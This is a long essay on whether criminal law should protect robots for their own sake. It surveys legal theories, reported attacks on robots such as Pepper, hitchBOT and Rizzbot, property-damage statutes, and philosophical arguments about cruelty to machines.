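# Robot dignity and robot rights: should criminal law protect robots themselves?

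## What would it mean for criminal law to protect a robot for its own sake?

The debate over "robot rights" in ethics and law is about whether people can owe anything to a robot itself, as distinct from its owner or the people around it. The narrower question for criminal law is whether a state should ever punish someone for what he did *to the robot*. At present the law protects a robot much as it protects a car, as property. Someone who smashes another person's robot commits an offence against the owner, but an owner who smashes his own robot usually commits no offence.

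Suppose a man beats a humanoid robot with an iron bar in a public square. The robot raises its arms in front of its face and says "please stop" until it breaks. The possible victims are the owner, who has lost an expensive machine; the people in the square, some of whom go home shaken after watching something that looked a lot like the beating of a person; and the robot itself, which pleaded, or at least produced the sentences of someone pleading.

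If the law punishes someone for mistreating a robot, but does so for the sake of the owner or onlookers, it protects the robot indirectly. The legal scholar Kamil Mamak, in *Mistreatment of robots*, defends such a ban, "not for the sake of robots but for the sake of humans". Direct protection means an offence that exists for the robot's own sake and treats the robot as the victim.

A law that protects robots for their own sake could prohibit the same conduct, with the same penalty, as one that protects them for indirect reasons. The difference becomes clear when a man beats his own robot at home, in private. No owner complains and no bystander suffers, so most of the indirect reasons for punishing him no longer apply. One that remains is that the beating may make him less kind to people. Immanuel Kant held that a man who has his old dog shot breaks no duty to the dog, but damages the kindly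 qualities that he owes to other people. *Should Violence Against Robots Be Banned?* (Mamak, 2022) describes how writers on robots have adopted this argument. If beating robots at home left people exactly as kind to other humans as before, anyone who still wanted to punish the man would have to think either that he showed a rotten character or that he wronged the robot, and only the second reason would make the robot a victim.

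### The terms

Here, a robot is a machine with a physical body that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world. This excludes chatbots and other software without a body. The German criminal lawyer Tatjana Hörnle (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, makes nearly the same distinction, on the grounds that safeguards are needed mainly because robots can touch objects and human bodies. A social robot is designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or displays of emotion, and a humanoid robot has a body shaped like a human one. Most robots in use, such as welding arms and vacuum cleaners, are neither social nor humanoid.

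A being has moral status if how we treat it matters for its own sake. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby is one example. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and many philosophers think it is what makes a being a moral patient.

An interest is a stake that a being has in how things go for it. When a car needs oil, the stake belongs to the driver. Dignity is a worth that makes it wrong to degrade its bearer or treat it as a mere means, even if this causes no pain. A nurse who poses an unconscious patient for a comic photograph violates the patient's dignity, though the patient feels nothing and may never find out. The robot in the square might therefore be a victim if it has either interests or dignity.

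A right is a claim that others must respect, and a legal right is one that a public authority will enforce. Christopher Stone, an American lawyer who argued in the 1970s that trees should have legal standing, set three conditions for holding a legal right. *The rights of robots* (McNally and Inayatullah, 1988) applies them to machines. The thing must be able to bring a legal action on its own behalf, the court must take the injury *to it* into account, and the relief must benefit it. Stone contrasted an owner who collects damages for a beaten slave with a slave who sues for his own pain. A guardian can sue on behalf of a child, so the right-holder need not be able to speak in court. When the owner of a smashed robot recovers its price, the robot meets none of Stone's conditions.

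Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or duties in law. Criminal law may be able to protect a robot for its own sake without first making it a legal person.

### Animals and companies

Many countries punish cruelty to animals without making the animals legal persons. A dog, for example, cannot own property or sue. Whether the dog is the victim of the crime is surprisingly unsettled. As McNally and Inayatullah point out, one can read a cruelty statute as giving the human public a right to see the culprit punished, or one can read the humans as agents and the animal as the real party in interest. The wording of the statute fits both readings, so we have to choose between them by looking at the reasons for having the statute.

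Companies, by contrast, have legal rights but are not protected for their own sake. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and in some legal systems it can commit crimes. It can also be the victim of one, as when a clerk steals from its account. Nobody thinks the company minds, but the law treats it as the victim to protect the people who own it, work for it or trade with it.

A parliament could make robots legal persons, and make it a crime to steal from their bank accounts, without protecting any robot for its own sake. The version of robot personhood that Hörnle describes in civil law would exist for the benefit of accident victims. Manufacturers or owners would have to provide the robot with funds to compensate people it injures.

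Personhood is not much of an obstacle either. In *Recognising rights for robots*, Bennett and Daly (2020) consider separately whether robots could, will and should have rights. On the first question, they look at how the law has treated persons and non-persons in the past, and conclude that the concept of personhood is fluid enough that lawmakers could arguably extend it to robots. That seems right, and it leaves nearly all of the difficulty in whether robots should have rights.

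### What would justify the punishment

A state that punishes people owes them a reason, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about which reasons are good enough. Whether a robot can be a victim depends heavily on which reasons one accepts.

Under the harm principle, which goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a state may make conduct criminal only to prevent harm to others. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later defined "harm" more precisely as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. On this view, the robot in the square is a victim only if it has interests. A crushed arm is damage, but it harms the robot only if it makes things worse *for the robot*. The legal question therefore depends on what robots are, and there is little evidence about that. Mamak notes that writers on the subject rarely dispute that a robot with the right qualities, such as the ability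 to feel pain, could have rights, but that nobody knows how to establish whether a given machine has them.

The offence principle allows a state to forbid conduct, such as public nudity, that causes others serious disgust, shock or distress, even where it sets back none of their interests. Mamak's proposal comes close to this. He would ban violence against robots in public and leave it legal in private, just as people may go naked at home. Although he speaks of protecting "public morality", his reasoning relies on the discomfort of witnesses. He openly counts it as an advantage that a legislature could pass such a law soon, without first deciding whether robots have moral status. But for the same reason, the law would give robots no direct protection. An attack that was criminal in a public square would be lawful in a living room, even if it did the same thing to the robot. A robot could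 be a victim under the offence principle only if it were capable of distress, and it would then probably have interests that the harm principle already covers.

Legal moralism is the view that a state may punish conduct because it is wrong, even if it harms nobody. It looks like the easiest road to direct protection, since a prosecutor would not have to show that anything went badly for the robot. There is a catch. The wrong might lie entirely in the man. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Mamak quotes, holds that "Viciousness towards robots is real viciousness", and he means this as a claim about the vicious person. A moralist who agrees with Sparrow could convict the man of a crime without a victim. To make the robot the victim, the moralist must show that the man wronged *it*, which requires a moral patient just as the harm principle does. What moralism changes is the kind of moral patient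 that will do. A being with dignity but no feelings would qualify, if such a being is possible. (John Danaher has used legal moralism to build a case for banning certain sex robots.)

*The Constitutional Deficiencies of the German Rechtsgutslehre* (Stuckenberg, 2013) summarizes the German doctrine of legal goods, or *Rechtsgutslehre*, as holding that a criminal provision is legitimate only if it protects a "personal legal good" such as life, health, liberty or property. Public morality does not count as such a good. This thinking helped remove adultery, sodomy and bestiality from the German Criminal Code in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

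Claus Roxin, the doctrine's best-known defender, defines legal goods in *The Legislation Critical Concept of Goods-in-law under Scrutiny* as the circumstances and purposes necessary for the individual's free development, the realisation of his basic rights, and a system of government built on that aim. The state must not punish conduct that impairs neither anyone's free development nor the social conditions for it. Roxin calls the harm principle a relative of his doctrine, and the two give the same answers for most crimes, but they may differ on robots. Under the harm principle, a robot would only need to have an interest, at least if "others" can include beings that are not human. Roxin's definition requires much more, because the robot would have to be an *individual* with basic rights to develop freely. Animals already strain the definition, and Stuckenberg reports that German scholars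 have argued in recent years over whether animal rights can be a legal good at all. The case for robots would presumably have to wait until the case for animals is settled.

Legally, the doctrine would do very little to bind a German parliament that wanted to protect robots. In February 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the crime of sexual intercourse between siblings, which most German criminal law teachers had regarded as a taboo with no legal good behind it. The court held that the elected legislature chooses which interests to protect, within the limits of the constitution, and that the doctrine adds no stricter test. Even so, the court's *Criminal liability of sibling incest is constitutional* (2008) accepts several aims for the law, including protecting the family order, protecting the weaker partner and avoiding genetic disease. Roxin calls this a curious self-contradiction.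 Stuckenberg finds the reasoning about incest poor but sides with the court on the doctrine, because what a legislature should not do is different from what it legally cannot do.

He also objects that calling something a "legal good" only records that someone has judged it worth protecting. Adding "the integrity of robots" to the list of legal goods would therefore not settle whether it belongs there.

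### Victims are not offenders

Much of the writing on robots and criminal law concerns whether a robot could *commit* a crime, which requires different capacities from being a victim of one. Hörnle suggests that it might be enough for a robot offender to grasp what people around it label right and wrong, understand their reasons, and adapt its behaviour. She contrasts such a robot with animals, young children and people with severe mental illness, whom criminal law does not hold liable. Yet the law protects all of them. A robot might therefore be a victim even if it is far too simple to blame. Being clever enough to stand trial, moreover, would not show that it has anything at stake in how people treat it.

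### How the question reached criminal lawyers

The idea of protecting robots for their own sake is about as old as the word "robot". Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, starts with Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which a Humanity League protests against the exploitation of robots, and notes that the philosopher Michael Scriven mused in 1960 about "Societies for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots". Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, titled one section "Should Robots Have Civil Rights?" and imagined a robot called Oscar who obeys the same psychological laws as a human. He found the usual arguments against Oscar's being conscious bad and the arguments for it almost non-existent. He said his own interest was in how to speak about humans, but he warned that the puzzle might turn into a political dispute much sooner than anyone expected. In 1988 McNally and Inayatullah, who came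 to the subject through a futures research programme in the Hawaii courts, forecast a strong possibility that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years. The rights they thought robots might demand included the right "to be recognized as victims of crimes". Inayatullah (1998), in *The Rights of Your Robots*, called this work the most ridiculed thing he had written. Colleagues in Pakistan asked why he worried about robots when they themselves had no human rights.

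By 2024, a mainstream survey of criminal law included the question. Hörnle raises it through a discussion of sex robots. People who want to ban them mostly point to remote harms, which are harms that the act may make more likely later, such as worse treatment of women. She then makes several remarks, of quite different kinds, about where the debate might go.

1. Policy debates might at some point stop turning only on remote harms to humans, on collective concerns such as gender equality and on human morals, and take in the interests or rights of individual robots. She raises this as a question about the future and does not forecast it.
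2. Calls to prohibit sex with robots might then refer to the robot's own dignity. This too is a question, about what campaigners could come to say. She does not say that they would be right.
3. Debates about slavery might re-emerge. Again a question.
4. It would at present be premature to claim that humans and robots should be treated as equivalent. This is the one claim about what ought to be.
5. As long as robots differ from humans in body, social competence and emotional expressivity, humans are unlikely to extend to them the rights they grant one another. This is a prediction.
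6. Until there are robots that resemble humans in all or most physiological and psychological respects, even tremendous cognitive ability is unlikely to set off widespread demands for equal treatment. Also a prediction.

Both predictions are plausible, and experiments on how people respond to different robots are relevant to them. But both could come true without settling whether robots deserve rights, since people have often failed to demand rights for beings that deserved them. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Mara, 2015) addresses what artificial beings deserve. It argues that one that differed from humans in no morally relevant respect would deserve similar consideration, and that its not being human would barely reduce what people owed it. If Hörnle's forecast is right, hardly anyone would demand rights for such a being if it looked like a filing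 cabinet, while a machine with an expressive face and no inner life might get much more support.

The word "premature" implies that the claim could one day be timely, but Hörnle does not say what would have to change.

Hörnle's predictions also concern *equal* treatment, the rights that humans grant one another. An offence of cruelty to robots would not require robots to be our equals, just as laws against beating dogs do not require dogs to be the equals of their owners. Hörnle leaves room for such an offence, writing that thinking about the interests of robots would also bear on whether to criminalise "selected conduct" to protect them.

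## What does the law do today when someone attacks a robot?

The law treats a robot as property, so the consequences for someone who attacks one depend largely on whether the owner complains and how much the robot was worth. In *Rage against robots*, Oravec (2023) could find no figures on how often people attack robots, so the evidence consists of incidents that made the news.

### Some attacks and how they ended

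In September 2015, a drunken 60-year-old man walked into a SoftBank phone shop in Kanagawa, Japan, and kicked Pepper, a humanoid robot that greeted customers. Police arrested him. According to The Japan Times' *Drunken Kanagawa man, 60, arrested after kicking SoftBank robot* (2015), he admitted damaging property and said he had not liked a store clerk's attitude. Investigators said that Pepper now moved more slowly and that its computer might be broken. The man was almost certainly angry at a human clerk, since the police also said that the clerk was unhurt. But Love, in *A drunk man's assault on a robot raises unusual legal issues*, took the clerk to be Pepper and found it significant that a man had attributed an attitude to a machine. It is unknown whether a court convicted him.

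A month earlier, someone in Philadelphia had removed the head of hitchBOT, a child-sized robot that two Canadian professors had sent hitchhiking across the United States, relying on drivers to lift it into their cars. DeKok (2015), in *No plans to probe hitchhiking robot vandalism*, quotes a police spokeswoman who said that her force would "absolutely investigate" if the owners filed a complaint, but could do nothing without one. The owners did not want a prosecution. According to McMaster University's *hitchBOT creators*, the team did not even want to know who had done it. Many of the robot's more than 43,000 Twitter followers (PhillyVoice, 2015) presumably minded a good deal, but the police did not investigate because the owners did not file a complaint.

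In August 2019 someone kicked and knocked over a Knightscope K5, a 400-pound security robot on wheels, in a parking garage in Hayward, California. The city had brought it in because of vandalism in the garage, according to the City of Hayward's *Security robot comes to downtown Hayward*. Just before it fell, the K5 photographed a young man running up. The Associated Press' *Vandalized robot may solve mystery of its own attack* (2019) reports that police published the pictures and asked for help finding him. The manufacturer called the attack "brutal" but, according to Fox News, saw no sign of long-term damage. It is unclear whether the police ever found him.

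More recent attacks have targeted robots that earn money. On 16 September 2025 the streamer Darren Watkins, known as IShowSpeed, met Rizzbot, a humanoid robot that tells jokes and teases passers-by, on a street in Austin, Texas. The lawyer for the company that owns the robot says in Fox 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed* that Watkins put it in a headlock, punched it in the face and pinned it down while it tried to stand up. In December the company, Social Robotics, sued Watkins and two management firms for $1 million. The complaint alleges that he "intentionally assaulted" the robot, according to Complex's *IShowSpeed Sued for Damaging Rizzbot After Punching Robot Twice*. That phrase is normally used for crimes against people, but the company is the plaintiff and would receive any money awarded. It wants the price of the robot, which its lawyer calls a total loss, and compensation for missed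 bookings, including an appearance on an American football programme. Austin police said in December that their own investigation was still open. The outcomes of the lawsuit and the investigation are unknown.

The lawyer also says that Rizzbot is working again and has been on Jimmy Fallon's television show. The company can still claim a loss as the owner, because it lost a machine even though it kept using the character. Anyone who wanted to call Rizzbot a victim would have to say whether the victim was the wrecked machine or the character that kept performing without it.

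Driverless cars are also robots under the definition used here, though not social ones. The San Francisco District Attorney has charged a man over several attacks on cars run by Waymo, a driverless taxi company. Prosecutors allege that on 11 August 2025 he climbed onto one of the cars and stamped on the windscreen with both feet until it caved in. A passenger was inside who, unlike the car, could be a victim. The outcome of the case is also unknown.

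### What makes it a crime

The English offence of criminal damage is fairly typical. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person commits it if he intentionally or recklessly destroys or damages someone else's property without lawful excuse. He is reckless if he knows that he may cause the damage and unreasonably takes the risk. The German version, section 303 of the Criminal Code, requires intent.

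An owner can generally destroy his own robot because the offence requires property "belonging to another". That requirement is not met when he smashes his own robot, however he does it and however the robot reacts. Lintvedt and Sandvik (2025) point out in *Robots*, a chapter for criminologists, that it also does not matter how human or pet-like the robot looks. There are some exceptions, all of which protect other people. In England, a man who wrecks a robot that he rents, or owns jointly with his sister, damages property that also belongs to someone else. He can also commit a graver form of the offence with his own robot if he means to endanger someone's life by the damage or is reckless about that, for example by setting fire to it in a block of flats.

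Under this rule, a neighbour who hears a robot pleading, runs in and drags its owner off it has used unlawful force on the owner, because in law no person was being attacked. The neighbour would probably have a defence if he honestly believed that he was hearing a human being, but once he saw that it was a robot, he could no longer use force to stop the owner.

An owner can also give others permission to kick or hit a robot. Oravec notes that videos of people kicking a dog-like robot made by Boston Dynamics have led to copycat videos and much debate about the treatment of robots. The people in the company's own videos committed no offence because they were testing the robot's balance with the company's permission, but a stranger who kicked the same robot in the street might be committing one.

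He would have to damage it, though. In 2017 a drunken engineer allegedly knocked over a K5 in the car park of its manufacturer in Mountain View, California. The robot seemed to be working fine afterwards, and the police arrested him for alleged prowling and public intoxication, according to Business Insider's *A Silicon Valley engineer was arrested after allegedly knocking down a 300-pound*. Pushing over a person who gets up unhurt is still a crime against that person, but in the K5 case the police had to rely on offences that had nothing to do with the robot.

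The attacks on robots that Oravec lists include several that need not cause damage, such as shouting abuse at them or tricking delivery robots into dangerous manoeuvres in traffic. People also deface robots in ways that look like an attempt to humiliate them, which she suggests may be a "personal" attack on the robot more than an attack on anyone's property. Under the English law of criminal damage, paint that costs money to remove is damage, whatever the painter meant by it, but shouting abuse is not. Someone who lures a delivery robot into the road commits the offence if a car hits it, because he knew that might happen, but does not commit criminal damage if the robot gets safely across.

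The offence is also a poor fit for attacks on what a robot has learned. Lintvedt and Sandvik describe Aibo, a robot dog that develops a "personality" from the data it gathers about its user. Someone who erased those data would take away most of what the user was attached to without physically damaging the robot. Germany has a separate offence of unlawfully deleting or altering data, in section 303a, but it would apply in the same way to a deleted spreadsheet.

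### Attacking a robot in self-defence

Some people have a good reason to destroy a robot. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Hörnle considers someone who shoots down a very expensive drone to stop it taking pictures. A defence of necessity, which excuses a person who chooses the lesser evil, may fail because the drone could be worth far more than the privacy it threatens. German self-defence law is more generous to the defender because it does not weigh the attacker's loss against the defender's. But it requires an "unlawful attack", and Hörnle leaves open whether only a human being can make one.

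If a human pilot is using the drone to spy, he is arguably the attacker and the drone his tool. The hard case is a robot that acts on its own. Under section 228 of the German Civil Code, a person may destroy someone else's property to avert a danger that comes from it, so long as the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. Lawyers apply this rule to dogs that bite, and it would work well enough for a runaway robot. It also gives the robot slightly more protection than a human attacker has, because the defender must weigh the damage against the danger. However, the damage he must weigh is the owner's loss.

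### What the robot was worth

Many legal systems grade property damage by its cost. Under the Texas Penal Code, damage of between $750 and $2,500 is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail, and damage of $2,500 to $30,000 is a felony punishable by 180 days to two years. The amount is the cost of repair or, if the property can't be repaired, its market value. If the market value can't be determined, the amount is the cost of replacing the property.

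Rizzbot cost upwards of $15,000 to build, so destroying it on purpose would fall in the felony range. The materials in hitchBOT cost about C$2,500, or US$1,900 at the time, so destroying it would have been a misdemeanour in Texas. One of the professors who made it said that a new one would also take "hundreds of hours of work". If a prosecutor could count that time as part of the loss, the charge might rise to a felony.

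On this scale, the law protects a $100,000 welding arm far more than a cheap robot with a face and a voice. The man in the square, who beat a humanoid robot while it begged him to stop, would face the same charge as someone who wrecked a vending machine of equal value. A judge with some discretion over the sentence might consider cruelty or frightened onlookers, but the robot's begging has no bearing on the offence itself. Rizzbot's lawyer asks what the "true value" of a robot is when it has a personality and a following on social media. That is a fair question for a civil court, which will answer it with a sum of money payable to Social Robotics.

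### Police and delivery robots

Police forces in some American states use Spot, the Boston Dynamics robot dog, to search houses, according to Lintvedt and Sandvik. Federal law makes it a crime to maliciously harm a police dog or horse, with up to ten years in prison if the animal dies. This law does not cover a robot dog, because it is not an animal.

Section 305a of the German Criminal Code punishes the destruction, in whole or in part, of valuable technical equipment that the police, the armed forces, the fire service or rescue services need for their operations. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, compared with two for ordinary property damage. The section does not mention robots, but an expensive bomb-disposal robot would very likely qualify. The penalty is higher because people may come to harm if the emergency services cannot do their work, which is why a radio mast can also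 qualify.

Virginia's traffic code gives a delivery robot on a pavement or crossing the rights and duties of a pedestrian, so a driver who must stop for a pedestrian must also stop for the robot. The rule keeps traffic orderly and lets the delivery companies operate. A passer-by who kicks the robot over has damaged a company's property but has not committed an assault, even though the traffic code treats the robot as a pedestrian.

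### Offences written for human victims

Most crimes against people are worded in a way that excludes robots. Love reports that after the attack on Pepper, Japanese law allowed a charge of damaging property but not of injury or assault, because those offences require a human victim. Yueh-Hsuan Weng, a researcher on robot law, thought this inadequate and argued that robots were a "third existence" between people and property, with a claim to legal protection of their own. The law professor Ryan Calo was also willing to consider special protection, but only because of "how human beings project life onto these things".

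Texas assault law excludes robots because they are not legally persons. A person commits assault if he causes bodily injury to another, and the Penal Code defines bodily injury to include any impairment of physical condition. Rizzbot's physical condition was impaired, but "another" means another person, and the Code counts only living human beings and organisations such as companies as persons. Social Robotics is therefore a person under the Code, but Rizzbot is not.

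A German court could not easily interpret an offence against a person to cover robots. The constitution allows punishment only for conduct that a statute had already made criminal, and German courts take this to forbid them from stretching an offence beyond its wording to a defendant's disadvantage. The offence of bodily harm in section 223 requires harm to "another person", so parliament would have to change that wording for the offence to cover robots.

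Hörnle's own example is less clear-cut. She asks, without answering, whether recording a robot's spoken words might be a crime under section 201 of the Criminal Code, which covers anyone who records the privately spoken words "of another" without authority. The question could arise if a care robot looked after an old woman at home and her nephew hid a recorder in the bedroom.

If the recorder picks up the woman's words, the nephew has committed the offence, regardless of the robot. He has also committed it if the recorder picks up her doctor speaking to her live through the robot's loudspeaker, because the words are the doctor's. The answer is less clear if it picks up only the robot, telling her in a sentence it generated itself that she has forgotten her heart pills. Those words are private and, in the everyday sense, spoken. Whether they are the words "of another" depends on whether a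 robot can be "another", and the German phrase does not contain the word "person", which rules robots out of section 223.

The purpose of the section strongly supports the opposite conclusion. It lets people talk freely without fear that a passing remark will be preserved and used against them. No robot today is known to avoid speaking for fear of being recorded, and many robots record a great deal themselves. If a court still wanted to convict the nephew, it would probably be because he had learned about his aunt's heart, which is a reason to protect her rather than the robot.

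Even if a robot could be "another", two further requirements would cause trouble. Recording is an offence only if nobody has authorised it. If the robot's owner could give permission, the right would in practice be the owner's, and if only the robot could, courts would need a way to tell whether it had agreed. Prosecutors also generally need a request from the injured party to pursue this offence, so a robot would need a guardian to make one for it. Without a guardian, the matter could be dropped, as it was when hitchBOT's owners preferred not to pursue it.

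Insult is the offence whose wording could most easily cover robots. Section 185 makes insult punishable without naming a victim, and German courts have accepted that some organisations, as well as individuals, can be insulted. So a robot could be a victim even though it is not human, but only if it had honour, meaning a claim to respect that a contemptuous remark could deny. At present, robots seem to have no such claim. Calling Pepper an idiot is therefore an insult only if the speaker means the shop staff.

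The same difficulty affects Oravec's suggestion that some future laws might treat attacks on robots as hate crimes. The definition she uses requires the offender to act out of hostility towards a protected characteristic of the victim. If a man smashes a delivery robot because he hates robots, the victim under present law is the delivery company, and he may feel no hostility towards the company.

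## Could cruelty to robots be punished for the sake of humans?

Property law mostly lets an owner do as he likes with his own robot, so anyone who wants to stop him needs another reason. Four main arguments don't require the robot to feel anything. They concern what the cruelty may lead to, what it shows about the person who commits it, the people who have to watch it, and the people who love the robot.

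### Does cruelty to robots spread to people?

Kant's remark about the old dog contains a prediction. He thought that someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". The robot researcher Kate Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, applied this to machines. She explored whether our habit of projecting emotions onto social robots could lead to limited legal protection for them, on the model of animal abuse laws. Her argument runs roughly like this:

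1. People respond to social robots somewhat as they respond to animals, even when they know that the robots feel nothing.
2. Someone who is cruel to a thing that acts as if it were in pain has to stifle his sympathy, and he gets better at this with practice.
3. The habit carries over to animals and people, who really can suffer.
4. The state may forbid conduct that makes people more dangerous to others.
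5. So the state may forbid cruelty to social robots.

Another version of the argument is that cruelty to robots sets a bad example. A child who sees her parents scream at a robot and hit it may conclude that this is an acceptable way to treat people.

The comparison with animal law helps Darling's argument less than it seems to. Most people who support animal cruelty laws today do so because animals suffer. Darling's argument can't rely on that reason, so it depends on step 3 being true.

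A direct test of step 3 would randomly assign some people to abuse robots and others to do something harmless, then compare how the two groups treated people or animals. Darling said in a 2021 interview with the philosopher Evan Selinger, *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, that "we just don't have the empirical answers yet". Some more recent experiments study people who watch robot abuse rather than people who commit it. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) showed 201 people one of three short videos, including one in which a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. This can show how viewers judge such a person, but not whether he was later violent toward people.

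The evidence from animals is indirect too. Darling points to abuse-reporting laws in many American states, which reflect that animal abuse and child abuse often occur together. The philosopher Paula Sweeney replies that this is only a correlation, and that an aggressive temperament could easily explain both. The correlation is reason enough to send a social worker to a house where someone tortures cats. But it doesn't show that the children would be safer if he stopped, which is the kind of effect a ban on cruelty to robots is supposed to have.

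*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) has the same limitation. It reports an association, and people who are nasty to robots may simply be nasty people. The paper also cites earlier findings that count somewhat against step 3. People abuse a robot more readily than they abuse a person, feel less empathy when they watch someone else do it, and are generally unmoved when a robot pleads for sympathy. This suggests most people keep robots and humans in separate categories. In the studies it cites, verbal abuse made up between 10% and over 40% of what people said to artificial agents, so if practice at abuse matters, people are already getting a lot of it.

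Violent video games are the closest parallel to robot cruelty that researchers have studied at length, and they still disagree about the effects. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes two camps that are scornful of each other. One, which includes many social psychologists, thinks violent media obviously make people more violent. The other, which includes many scholars of games and culture, sees little or no evidence of this and points out that nobody has found an effect on national rates of violent crime. Both could be partly right, since a game might make its players a little more irritable for an hour without causing any extra assaults. But a legislator would need evidence about assaults to justify a new crime.

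Sweeney thinks that animals are the wrong comparison. She sees a social robot as a machine overlaid with a fictional character that we largely make up ourselves. We feel sorry for a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa much as we cry at a film, and we may be laughing about the film minutes after it ends. We also let people enjoy a lot of violence in games and sport. Millions of people, including children, watch boxers injure each other.

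She also considers whether attacking robots could train people to be violent towards humans. She admits that kicking a robot is much more like kicking a person than pressing a button on a console is. But a robot has no sweat, blood or warm skin, and even if engineers added these, someone sure that it felt no pain would still not face the emotional barrier to hurting a person. She concludes that indirect harm gives little support to legal rights for social robots. Such rights might also hinder the use of helpful robots, like those that keep dementia patients company.

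Her criticism of step 3 seems right, but she is less careful with the evidence on her own side. She suggests that violent games help teenagers develop, citing studies in which teenagers who play them have better mental health and closer families, but this evidence is also correlational.

The comparison with fiction may also fail for some robots. Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019), in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, imagine a robot that struggles, staggers, tries to flee and begs other people for help. They think it might arouse pity or cruelty beyond anything we feel towards a character in a book, even if we know it feels nothing. Sparrow adds that many people who build social robots hope the robots will teach children or change patients' habits. This can only work if what people do with robots carries over into the rest of their lives, and it would be odd if that were true of kindness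 but never of cruelty.

Coghlan and his colleagues think that young children are the most likely to change, and that animals may be especially exposed to the results because the law protects them so little. They cite a study in which some children kicked and punched a service robot in a shopping mall when their parents weren't there. But criminal law can't do much about a six-year-old, so a ban would have the least reach over the people for whom the argument is strongest. Parents and teachers can do more. Sweeney says that teaching a child to destroy teddy bears in sacrificial ceremonies is legal but not good parenting.

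Coghlan and colleagues suggest that laws against cruelty to robots are perhaps "excessive in a liberal society". That is hard to dispute on the present evidence. Cruelty to robots might make some people worse, but a state should have more than that possibility to go on before it imprisons or even fines someone.

### Is it enough that the man is cruel?

Sparrow wants an argument that doesn't depend on psychologists' findings. He starts from virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges actions by the character they come from. Suppose a man owns two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is always polite to the white one, but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Or suppose, as in Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, that you find your ex laughing while using a baseball bat to hit a robot made to look like you. Most of us would think something was wrong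 in both cases, even if neither person ever hurt a human being.

1. Being cruel is partly a matter of what a person feels and enjoys, and not only of what he causes.
2. Only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot that acts as if it were suffering.
3. So the way someone treats a robot can show real cruelty, even if nobody suffers and he never treats anyone else worse because of it.
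4. The state may punish conduct that shows serious vice.
5. So the state may punish him.

The first three steps are Sparrow's, and he says they give us reason to criticise the man. A legal moralist has to add the rest.

Step 2 is open to doubt, since many gentle people enjoy very violent games. Sparrow says that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is itself unethical. That is a respectable moral view, but if it were enough for a conviction, people who enjoy violent films could be convicted too.

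Sparrow does not think that kindness to robots is a virtue. Someone who pats his robot dog every day, takes it for walks and speaks to it gently isn't showing real kindness, because virtue requires understanding how the world is, and there is nobody there to be kind to. Sparrow suspected that many people shared this intuition but regretted that he hadn't run an experiment. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested the idea and did not confirm it. The curve that best fitted participants' ratings of virtue was symmetrical, which suggests that people give credit for treating robots well much as they give blame for treating them badly. This is evidence against Sparrow's guess about other people's intuitions, but not against the claim that a legal moralist needs, that cruelty to robots is a vice.

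The legal version has a problem at step 4. Sparrow compares cruelty to a robot with a hopelessly bungled attempted murder, which we judge to be nearly as bad as murder because the motive is the same. Criminal law does punish some hopeless attempts. In England, a man who shoots a corpse, thinking it is his sleeping rival, can be guilty of attempted murder. But that man is trying to kill someone, whereas a man who knows he is hitting a machine isn't trying to hurt anyone, so all that remains is the pleasure he takes in it. We don't prosecute people for gloating over a neighbour's bankruptcy, although it may show an equally nasty character.

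Cruelty to a robot would also be hard to prove. Engineers kick Boston Dynamics robots to test their balance, and a sadist's kick would look much the same, so a court would have to determine whether the defendant did it for pleasure.

A legal moralist could reply that courts routinely consider motives and that a racist motive can lead to a longer sentence, but in those cases the motive makes an existing crime worse. If the man with the two butlers destroyed someone else's black robot out of racism, a judge might reasonably consider that motive when sentencing him for criminal damage. When he beats his own robot, there is no crime for the motive to aggravate. Hörnle notes in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* that lawmakers who seriously consider prohibitions will have to think about proportionality and *ultima ratio*, the principle that criminal law is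 a last resort. It is difficult to see how a private vice with no effect on anyone could pass that test, especially when the man's friends can show their disapproval by no longer visiting him.

### Violence in the street

If the harm to character is too uncertain and the vice too private, a legislator might look at the people who have to watch. This is where Mamak's proposal to ban public violence against robots comes in. In *Should violence against robots be banned?*, he builds it on the Polish law of contraventions, which are petty offences below the level of crimes. Article 140 of the Code of Contraventions punishes anyone who publicly commits an indecent act, such as going naked. Article 141 covers indecent words and pictures in public places. A separate Act of 1982 forbids drinking alcohol in public, except in places meant for it. From these he argues as follows:

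1. The law forbids some things in public that it allows at home.
2. It does so because they make witnesses uncomfortable.
3. Violence against life-like robots makes witnesses uncomfortable too.
4. So a consistent legal system should forbid it in public.

Step 2 is also why Mamak leaves private violence lawful, since behind closed curtains there is no witness to protect.

The same reasoning explains why Mamak identifies robots by appearance. Darling would protect social robots, but a passer-by often can't tell what a robot's social role is, whereas he can see at once whether it looks like a human or an animal. Mamak adds that a very sophisticated robot might look like a stone or a loaf of bread, and that few people would feel anything if someone kicked it. His draft reads: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." The offence would require intent,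 exempt artistic performances, and carry a fine or a reprimand, with no criminal record.

An offence of this kind would fill one of the gaps in property law by covering a kick that does no damage. But it might not cover one of the attacks Mamak uses to introduce the problem, because the target, the K5 security robot, looks more like a large egg on wheels than like anything alive.

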